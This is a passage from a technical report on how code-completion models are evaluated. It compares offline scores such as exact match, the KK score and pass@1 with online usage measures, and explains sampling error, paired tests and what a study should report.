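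Rated effort had the strongest correlation with usefulness, at 0.94, followed by rated accuracy at 0.87. The same people gave all three ratings one after another, which may have made the ratings more alike. Edit similarity, which measures how much text has to change, had a correlation of only 0.48 with rated effort, compared with 0.62 for passing the tests. This may be because correcting code also involves finding the mistake, which can take longer than typing the correction. The raters had the correct solution in front of them, so finding the mistake would take more effort for a developer at work.

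### How JetBrains chose its scores

Pavlichenko and colleagues labelled completions by hand for usefulness and measured how well several scores, including exact match, agreed with the labels. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Score | Single-line completions | Multi-line completions |
|---|---|---|
| KK score | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Rating by a language model | 0.57 | 0.50 |
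| Exact match | 0.49 | 0.28 |

Exact match did nearly as well on single lines but much worse on longer completions, which have more acceptable alternatives. The researchers don't say how many completions they labelled or what cut-offs they used to turn the scores into categories.

JetBrains developed the KK score. A program checks the predicted lines from the top and stops at the first one that doesn't closely resemble any line of the reference. The score is the number of lines that matched before that point, divided by the total number of predicted lines. If the first two of four predicted lines match and the third doesn't, the score is 0.5, whatever the fourth line contains. This imitates a developer who stops reading at the first bad line. A completion that stops too early can still score 1, because the lines it leaves out aren't counted.

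JetBrains uses the KK score, exact match and chrF++, a relative of ChrF, on its private benchmark JetComplete. Models rank quite differently there than on the public RepoBench:

| Model | RepoBench, exact match | JetComplete, exact match | JetComplete, KK score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Coder-8B | 37.5% | 18.0% | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 36.4% | 3.2% | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-5.7B | 35.3% | 39.6% | 0.62 |
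| Mellum, trained on completion examples | 28.5% | 30.4% | 0.63 |
| Mellum, also trained on preferences | 24.4% | 42.7% | 0.69 |

RepoBench scores only the first line, so it does not penalise a model for writing too much. JetComplete does, and Pavlichenko and colleagues suspect that Qwen's models often ran past the end of the gap. Mellum's last training step used pairs of better and worse completions. This lowered its RepoBench score by four points and raised its exact match on JetComplete by 12, so a team that relied on RepoBench would have rejected the change. The published data do not show whether users noticed the improvement, because JetBrains's online figures compare Mellum with a much smaller model that runs on the developer's own computer.

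The main online measure at JetBrains is the ratio of completed code, which De Moor and colleagues define as the number of characters that completion inserts divided by all the characters written. In Python, the ratio was 0.39 with Mellum and 0.25 with the small local model. The ratio gives long completions more weight than an acceptance count does, but it includes code that the developer later changes or deletes.

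### DevBench and its four scores

Microsoft's DevBench bases its test categories on usage records. Kumarappan and colleagues drew 50,000 logged completions, favouring those that developers had often rejected or heavily edited, and labelled 3,000 of them by type of task and mistake. They used these labels to define six categories, such as using a specialised library or extending a pattern in the surrounding code. The 1,800 test cases are spread evenly over the categories and six languages, whereas Python and JavaScript account for about 55% of completions in the logs. The average score therefore reflects performance on a balanced set of hard cases rather than on the mix of completions in developers' everyday work.

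DevBench reports pass@1, token similarity, exact match on the first line, and a rating from 0 to 10 for relevance and helpfulness. A language model gives the rating without running the code. On 450 completions that three people had also scored, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with theirs. Four of the nine models, most of them from spring 2026, had these results:

| Model | Pass@1 | First line exact, mean of six languages | Helpfulness rating |
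|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 45.6% | 6.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 53.3% | 7.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 41.1% | 6.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 42.6% | 9.13 |

GPT-5.5 leads on tests, DeepSeek on matching the first line, and Llama on helpfulness. Llama's high rating fits the finding that programmers often value code that fails its tests, but a judge that doesn't run code may also miss errors that would slow a developer down. Mistral Medium 3.5 received the highest rating of all, 9.22, but its first-line match and token similarity in C# were both zero. Its C# output was probably missing or unusable, so that rating is doubtful.

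### What outsiders can check

Anyone can download DevBench's cases and scoring code and test another model on them. Only Microsoft can check whether the categories represent the logs.

JetBrains has released several versions of Mellum, so outsiders can repeat the tests on RepoBench and other public benchmarks, but not the JetComplete tests, the hand-labelling or the measurements from users' editors. The models in JetBrains' editors also differ slightly from the released ones, because JetBrains trained them on three trillion tokens instead of four.

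For GitHub Copilot, outsiders can read a detailed account of the methods but cannot rerun the A/B tests, which require access to its users.

### GitHub Copilot's offline and online results

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, which Microsoft published in November 2026, has the most direct comparison of offline scores with real use. The team replaced three separate models with one, in two phases. The new model first learned to suggest edits near the cursor and farther away, and then also learned to complete code at the cursor. Along the way, the team ran full A/B tests on 20 candidate versions and compared the results with five offline benchmarks:

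- Augmented HumanEval removes code from short programs, has the model fill the gap and runs tests on the result.
- Simulation Tests replay recorded editing sessions and score each suggestion against examples that people have labelled good, acceptable or bad. A language model judges suggestions that match none of the examples.
- Output View Kind records what kinds of suggestion a model makes and how often it makes none.
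- Pseudo-Online Evaluation is the balanced test mentioned earlier, in which a language model judges a new model's suggestions in logged cases.
- Qualitative Must-Haves consists of 19 cases based on mistakes that the team found in earlier versions.

One online measure was accepted and retained characters, the amount of suggested text per user that developers had accepted and not undone after 30 seconds or five minutes. Another was the number of suggestions that each user explicitly dismissed. The team calculated rank correlations, which are negative if candidates with higher offline scores tend to have lower online results. Some of them were:

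| Offline score | Online result | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-line test accuracy | Characters retained, 30 seconds | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Multi-line test accuracy | Characters retained, 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Simulation Tests, total | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulation Tests, total | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Pseudo-Online, ratio of acceptances to rejections | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |
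| Pseudo-Online, ratio of acceptances to rejections | Characters retained, 30 seconds | 0.06 | −0.55 |

None of the correlations the team displays was statistically significant after correction for the number of pairs tested. Still, higher Pseudo-Online ratios were associated with fewer dismissals in both phases. Higher totals on the Simulation Tests were associated with more dismissals and also with more suggestions shown, so this score may partly reflect how often a model makes a suggestion.

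### How much the Copilot correlations can prove

These results are weak evidence against exact match, BLEU or token-level accuracy, because none of the five benchmarks uses those metrics. Augmented HumanEval comes closest. It removes code, as many completion studies do, but scores completions by running tests instead of comparing text.

Most of the correlations were also based on only 8 to 10 experiments. With ten experiments, a rank correlation has to be about 0.65 or stronger to be significant at the 0.05 level, even if the researchers test only one pair. A real but moderate relationship would usually go undetected. For the Pseudo-Online ratio and dismissals in Phase 2, the 95% interval ran from −0.92 to 0.34, so the true correlation could be anywhere from very strongly negative to modestly positive.

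Filtering weakens the correlations further. The team used offline scores to discard weak versions before the A/B tests, so the remaining candidates had more similar scores than the full set. A standard formula gives the size of the effect when researchers select on one score:

correlation after filtering = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation before filtering, and u is the standard deviation of the offline scores after filtering divided by their standard deviation before it. If r is 0.60 and filtering halves the standard deviation, the correlation drops to 0.30/√0.73, or about 0.35. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship and equal scatter around the line, so it only illustrates what may have happened here.

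The online results were noisy too. When the team tested the final model without its changes to the editor, retained characters after five minutes fell by 11.56%, with a margin of error of 7.83 points. Candidate models also differed in editor settings, and many were earlier candidates that had been trained further.

Higher offline scores may therefore still go with more useful completions, though these data don't establish it. The Facebook A/B tests offer more support. The models that were more accurate on logged completions also gained about 6% more acceptances, though the tests compared only two pairs of models.

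### Changes outside the model

How the editor displays suggestions can affect users even when the model stays the same. In one version of the Copilot editor software, a grey-text suggestion that the developer had ignored could reappear later as a suggested edit. The team ran an A/B test with the same model in both groups and stopped these repeats in one. In that group, dismissed suggestions per user fell by 22.40%, while accepted suggestions and retained characters did not change significantly. An offline test of the model's predictions would give both versions the same score.

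Timing and presentation also affected how many suggestions developers accepted. Waiting for the full response instead of showing the first part as soon as it arrived reduced accepted suggestions by 10.22%. When the team went back to an older method of speeding up the model's output, suggestions took 11.44% longer to appear on average and acceptances fell by 7.87%.

Scores and user behaviour can even move in opposite directions. The final model's multi-line accuracy on Augmented HumanEval was 82.3%, up from 75.9% for the Phase 1 model. But in an A/B test without the new editor settings, dismissals rose by 12.24% and characters retained after 30 seconds fell by 13.27%. The two results are not directly comparable, because the comparison group in the A/B test also had a separate completion model, which the offline comparison left out. With the new settings, dismissals were 10.06% lower than in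 the comparison group, and retained characters no longer differed significantly.

### Offline scores as cheap checks

A/B tests are too slow and risky to run on every change. Most of Copilot's ran for at least a week, and a bad candidate disrupts real users' work. The team did 35 training runs in Phase 2 alone and saved many versions from each, but A/B tested only ten candidates.

The team tested a version of the model from every 100 training steps on the 19 Qualitative Must-Haves. Only promising versions went on to the larger benchmarks, then to staff trials, and finally to users. The team created this small set after finding that models sometimes inserted correct code in the wrong place, a fault that neither the other benchmarks nor the A/B tests had revealed. In Phase 2, the set's correlations with retained characters were only 0.13 and 0.06. Versions with known faults had mostly dropped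 out before the A/B tests, and the rest had similar scores, so these low correlations do not make the set a poor filter.

Exact match can also help detect faults in a new version of a model. If the new version scores ten points lower than the old one on the same cases with the same processing, something has probably gone wrong, such as a formatting error or a failure to stop generating. The model's developers can start looking for the cause within minutes. A one-point gain is much weaker evidence of a benefit to users than a ten-point drop is of a fault.

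### Why acceptance rate is not a neutral standard

A tool can raise its acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept, by showing fewer suggestions. The rate is therefore an imperfect measure of usefulness, though it may seem more direct than exact match or BLEU. Suppose developers accept 30 of 100 suggestions, and a filter then hides 40, including five that they would have accepted. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 42% (25 of 60), although developers accept five fewer suggestions.

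De Moor and colleagues saw this pattern when they tested such filters in JetBrains editors. Acceptance rates rose by 33% to 48%, depending on the language, while the ratio of completed code fell by 10% to 14%, though these falls were not statistically significant because each test had fewer than 300 users. In a larger test with about 3,500 users, a model that decided when to request a completion raised the acceptance rate by 2.7% and lowered the ratio of completed code by 2.4%. Both changes were significant, according to the paper's table. Some developers may prefer fewer interruptions even if they have to type a little more, and neither measure shows which is better for them.

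Acceptance counts also don't measure how much of the code developers keep. When Copilot's retained characters fell by 13.27%, the number of accepted suggestions did not change significantly. Retained characters had also fallen with an earlier version of the model, and the team suspected that developers were accepting promising but incomplete suggestions and later rewriting or removing them. A rejection doesn't prove that a suggestion was wrong either, as the Code4Me data showed.

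People also accept wrong suggestions. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied 55 first-year programming students who wrote a Java program with a tool that suggested one line at a time. Without telling the students, the researchers mixed in suggestions that conflicted with what the student was trying to do, such as `count--` where the program needed `count++`. Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key also accepted more of these planted errors (rank correlation 0.73). Tab acceptance was almost uncorrelated with the number of tests their programs passed (−0.10).

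The 0.73 is partly to be expected, because a student who accepts nearly everything will also accept most of the errors. It still shows that a high acceptance rate can come from careless use as well as from good suggestions. The participants were beginners in a course that normally bans AI tools, so professional developers may catch more errors.

The acceptance rate in the same data depends heavily on how acceptance is defined. On average, students used Tab to accept about 17 suggestions that they did not immediately edit and another 18 that they did. They ignored about 36. The acceptance rate is about 48% if every Tab press counts, but about 23% if only the suggestions that students did not immediately edit count.

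## When can two published scores be compared?

Two published scores can be used to compare two models only if both models received the same test cases and input and were scored by the same rules. Scores from separate studies rarely meet these conditions, even when both studies report a percentage of correct completions.

### A tempting comparison

Ciniselli and colleagues report that T5 completed 69.3% of line ends correctly. Aye and colleagues report 54.2% for Facebook's subword Transformer on committed code, and 31.2% for the same trained model on logged completions. The table shows what each score measures:

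| | T5 | Facebook model, committed code | Facebook model, logged completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 69.3% | 54.2% | 31.2% |
| Target | end of a line | random identifier | identifier the developer accepted |
| Length | 1 to 10 tokens | 1 identifier | 1 identifier |
| Model's token unit | subwords, vocabulary of 32,000 | subwords, vocabulary of 10,000 | subwords, vocabulary of 10,000 |
| Language | Java | Hack | Hack |
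| Context | rest of the method, before and after the gap | up to 100 preceding tokens | up to 100 preceding tokens |
| Test source | open-source Android apps | Facebook's repository | use of Facebook's editor |
| Metric | exact match | top-1 accuracy | top-1 accuracy |

T5's test differs from the Facebook tests in every row. The difference in metric matters least, because top-1 accuracy and exact match are the same when the target is a single identifier. T5's test was harder in that the model often had to predict several tokens correctly, but easier in that it was given the code after the gap and many gaps contained only brackets or semicolons. T5's 15-point lead over the Facebook model therefore doesn't show which model is better. Ciniselli and colleagues write that a direct comparison with earlier completion results "is not possible", because most earlier studies predicted only the next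 token.

The two Facebook scores can be compared because Aye and colleagues kept the model, the context limit and the metric the same and changed only the test cases. The difference between the scores therefore reflects the test data rather than the model. The logged test set had about 340,000 cases, so the 23-point drop is too large to be due to chance.

Acceptance rates are just as hard to compare across studies. Izadi and colleagues compare Code4Me's rate of 4.91% with the 10% reported for IntelliCode Compose and list possible reasons for the difference. Code4Me competed with newer tools in the same editor, completed whole lines instead of method calls and arguments, and had less computing power to search for good completions.

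### How far one change can move a score

The examples below come from studies that changed one condition and kept the rest fixed. Most are about code completion, but the BLEU example comes from *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021), which scored the same English summaries of code with several BLEU variants. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What changed | Model and metric | Before | After | Source |
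|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers to accepted completions | dynamic n-gram, MRR | 67.4 | 43.5 | Hellendoorn and colleagues |
| Random identifiers to accepted completions | static n-gram, MRR | 15.8 | 14.9 | Hellendoorn and colleagues |
| Committed code to logged completions | whole-word Transformer, MRR | 52.4 | 26.7 | Aye and colleagues |
| Punctuation to identifiers | dynamic n-gram, MRR | 89.6 | 67.4 | Hellendoorn and colleagues |
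| Punctuation to identifiers | static n-gram, MRR | 61.0 | 15.8 | Hellendoorn and colleagues |
| Information from the developer's files added | n-gram, MRR | 14.9 | 43.5 | Hellendoorn and colleagues |
| Information from the developer's files added | neural network, MRR | 21.5 | 22.2 | Hellendoorn and colleagues |
| Code after the gap added | InCoder on Python, exact match | 41.0 | 51.2 | van der Heijden |
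| Top-1 accuracy to MRR | subword Transformer, committed code | 54.2 | 61.5 | Aye and colleagues |
| Lowest to highest BLEU variant | Deepcom, code summaries | 12.1 | 40.2 | *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* |

These shifts cannot serve as conversion factors, because they depend on the model. The dynamic n-gram model's score on accepted completions was 65% of its score on random identifiers. Applying that factor to the static n-gram model would give an MRR of 10.2 on accepted completions, but the model scored 14.9. Facebook's whole-word Transformer would get 33.8, but it scored 26.7.

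A change in test conditions or in the metric can reverse which of two models scores higher, whereas multiplying both scores by the same factor cannot. The neural network beat the n-gram model by 6.6 points without information from the developer's files and lost by 21.3 points with it. In the study of code summaries, the model Astattgru beat CodeNN under one BLEU variant and lost to it under the others.

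### Levels, rankings and gains

Readers use published scores to draw different kinds of conclusion, and each needs its own assumption:

- **Levels.** "A scored 60% and B scored 55%, so A is five points better." This assumes that both models took the same test under the same conditions.
- **Rankings.** "A beat B in one study, so A will beat B on my code." This assumes that the new conditions don't favour B enough to reverse the order.
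- **Gains over a shared baseline.** "A beat the baseline by five points in one study and B beat it by eight in another, so B is better." This assumes that both studies ran the baseline in the same way and that a gain on one test would be about as large on the other.

Models can keep the same ranking even when all their scores change. The three Code4Me models ranked in the same order on masked code and in live use, although their scores differed greatly between the two. At Facebook, however, which training data worked best depended on the test set.

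The Facebook results also show the problem with comparing gains. The whole-word Transformer beat the n-gram model by 27.9 points on committed code but by only 12.2 on logged completions, although its score was about 2.5 times the n-gram model's on both tests. Changing from whole words to subword tokens added fairly similar numbers of points, 8.0 on committed code and 10.9 on the logs, but the relative gain rose from 17% to 54%. A reader with only the committed-code scores could not have known whether the gain in points or the relative gain would be similar on the logs.

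### What a valid comparison needs

Two scores can be compared directly only if they cover the same cases. Hellendoorn and colleagues list an MRR of 43.5% for their dynamic n-gram model and 40.7% for BMN#, a tool that recommends methods and fields by finding similar situations in its training code. But BMN#'s score covers only the cases it could answer, about 14% of the total. On those cases the n-gram model scored 38.0%, so BMN# was ahead.

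Excluding even a small number of test cases can change a score. Ciniselli and colleagues dropped a few hundred cases from each test set when they added an n-gram model that split some code differently. T5's score on Java constructs rose from 48.4% to 48.8%, although its predictions had not changed.

Scores on the same benchmark can be compared only if the models were also given the same context. CrossCodeEval comes with selected code from other files, but *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* discarded this selection and ran its own search. *Seed-Coder* (2025), which introduces a family of code models, reports using the benchmark's setting in which the reference completion helps to select the extra code, so its scores should not be compared with scores from ordinary retrieval. It also states its limits of 8,192 tokens in total, 2,048 from other files and 50 for the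 output.

The way researchers mark the gap can also reveal part of the answer. RoBERTa's standard format puts one mask in place of each missing token, so the model can infer how many tokens to write. Ciniselli and colleagues used a single mask for the whole gap instead, because that number would not be available in an editor.

Two scores can be compared only if both studies used the same rule for where a completion stops. *Codev-Bench* (2024) ran many models on the same completion tasks and found that some scored very low because they added too much after the code they were asked for, even though that code may have been good. StarCoder2-7B was one of the most affected. A study that trims the extra output measures something different from one that doesn't.

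Two published scores can be compared only if both studies used the same tokeniser and scoring code. Izadi and colleagues scored all three of their models with InCoder's tokeniser and stopped each one at the end of the line. The models still differed in how they chose tokens, because InCoder picked them at random according to their probabilities while the other two always took the most probable one. The version of the scoring software matters too. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* found faulty BLEU code in some versions of NLTK, a common Python library for language processing.

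If researchers publish the raw output for every case, before any trimming, others can rescore it with a different rule. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) note in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that the DevBench team released each model's raw completions. Saved output can still be rescored after a company changes or withdraws a model. Baltes and colleagues also cite a check of 18 papers that used OpenAI models and supplied their materials. Only five supplied enough to run, and none of those five runs fully reproduced the original results.

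*Codev-Bench*, DevBench and Code4Me each run several models under one protocol, which avoids many of these problems. However, no published study appears to have rerun a group of completion models specifically to check whether an earlier ranking holds. The clearest evidence that a common protocol can change a ranking still comes from the BLEU study of code summaries.

### Sampling error

Even a well-controlled score depends on which cases happened to be in the test set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the cases as a random sample from a much larger set of possible cases. For a score that gives each case 0 or 1, such as exact match, the standard error is:

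standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of cases. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. With an exact match of 50% on 1,000 cases, the standard error is 1.58 percentage points and the interval runs from about 47% to 53%.

| Number of cases | 95% interval around a score of 50% |
|---|---|
| 164 | ±7.7 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points |
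| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points |

A difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. If two models each score about 50% on separate sets of 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 4.4 percentage points either way.

The formula doesn't work for corpus-level BLEU, which is not an average over cases. Researchers can use a bootstrap instead. They draw cases at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, then recalculate both models' scores on it. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the difference between the scores varies. With this method, *Out of the BLEU* found that differences of less than two points were often not statistically significant, even before comparing the scores with human ratings.

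When a model picks tokens at random, its score also varies between runs. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Averaging repeated runs reduces this variation, but ten attempts at each of 1,000 cases are not 10,000 independent results. Miller recommends averaging the attempts for each case, then calculating the standard error over the 1,000 averages.

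A million masked cases would give a very narrow confidence interval, but if they are an unsuitable test, the score could still be far from the model's accuracy in real use.

### Paired tests for models that answer the same cases

If two models answer the same cases, researchers can compare them case by case. McNemar's test uses only the cases on which one model is right and the other wrong. If b is the number that only model A gets right and c the number that only model B gets right:

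McNemar statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level. In these two invented examples, the models have the same scores on 1,000 cases:

| | Models usually agree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 480 | 300 |
| Only A right | 50 | 230 |
| Only B right | 20 | 200 |
| Both wrong | 450 | 270 |
| Score of A | 53% | 53% |
| Score of B | 50% | 50% |
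| McNemar statistic | 12.9 | 2.1 |
| p-value | 0.0003 | 0.15 |

An unpaired test would give the same non-significant result for both examples. The paired test gives strong evidence for A when the models usually agree, because A wins 50 of the 70 cases that only one model gets right. When they often disagree, A wins 230 of 430 such cases, which could easily be chance. The 95% interval for A's lead is 1.4 to 4.6 points in the first example and −1.1 to 7.1 in the second. Readers cannot calculate this from the scores of 53% and 50% alone, which is another reason to publish the predictions.

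Ciniselli and colleagues used McNemar's test and also reported an odds ratio, which is the number of cases only one model got right divided by the number only the other got right. For T5 and RoBERTa on Java line ends, both without pretraining, the ratio was 8.87 and the scores were 61.0% and 38.9%. These figures imply that only T5 was right in about 25% of cases and only RoBERTa in about 3%. Pretraining raised T5's score by just 1.9 points, but the odds ratio of 1.44 implies that roughly one result in ten changed, with about 6% of cases newly right and 4% newly wrong.

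Studies that compare many models also need to correct for the number of comparisons. Nine models make 36 pairs, and at the 0.05 level about two of these would look significant by chance if all nine models were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) analyses six models together on 1,497 shared questions. It concludes that claims about pairs of models in a ranking hold up only if the analysis accounts for both the number of comparisons and the fact that the models answered the same questions.

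### Cases from one repository are not independent

The usual confidence interval and McNemar's test both assume independent cases. Cases from one repository share names, libraries and coding style, so a model that handles one of them well will probably handle others well too. A thousand cases from 50 repositories therefore contain less information than a thousand cases that each come from a different repository.

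With m cases per repository and a correlation of ρ between their results, the standard error grows by this factor:

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 20 cases per repository and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is √2.9, or 1.7. This widens the interval from ±3.1 to ±5.3 points, the width that about 345 independent cases would give.

Real test sets have repositories of different sizes, so Miller gives a more general formula, the clustered standard error, which adds up how results vary together within each group. In one reading test with several questions on each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, while in another it was only 10% larger. Researchers can apply the same correction to paired differences, or run a bootstrap that draws whole repositories instead of single cases.

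Cases from the same file are also not independent. Ciniselli and colleagues often took several cases from one method, so their 219,000 Java line-end cases come from far fewer methods. This hardly matters for T5's 22-point lead over RoBERTa, but could matter for a difference of a fraction of a point. Izadi and colleagues allowed at most ten trigger-point cases per file, which stops large files from dominating the result but doesn't make cases from the same file independent.

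### Published guidelines and a checklist

The guidelines by Baltes and colleagues, last revised in June 2026, require researchers to explain why each metric suits their study, and don't accept its use in earlier work as the only justification. They recommend repeating experiments and comparing models with a suitable statistical test, such as McNemar's or a bootstrap. They also recommend that researchers who adapt a benchmark report results on both the original and the new version where possible.

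Current practice falls well short of this standard. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that researchers rarely performed statistical tests. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025), which offers a 55-item checklist for benchmark builders, surveyed 572 code benchmarks. As cited by Baltes and colleagues, the survey found that 64.0% reported a single run without controlling for randomness and 82.5% did not address leaks of test data into training data.

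These guidelines cover many kinds of task. A code-completion study should report at least the following:

- **Cases:** the source and date of the code, the languages, the number of cases and repositories, all exclusions, and how the researchers chose the positions
- **Target:** what is missing, with separate scores by length and type of token
- **Input:** the code before and after the gap, any code from other files, the length limits, and whether the answer influenced the selection
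- **Model:** the exact version, any further training, and possible overlap between training and test code
- **Output:** the number of attempts, how the software picks tokens, the length limit, the stopping rule, and the treatment of empty predictions
- **Scoring:** the metric and its variant, the tokeniser, any clean-up of the text, and the software version
- **Uncertainty:** an interval that allows for related cases and, for two models, the number of cases that only one of them got right
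- **Files:** the cases, references, raw predictions and scoring code, or the reason for withholding them
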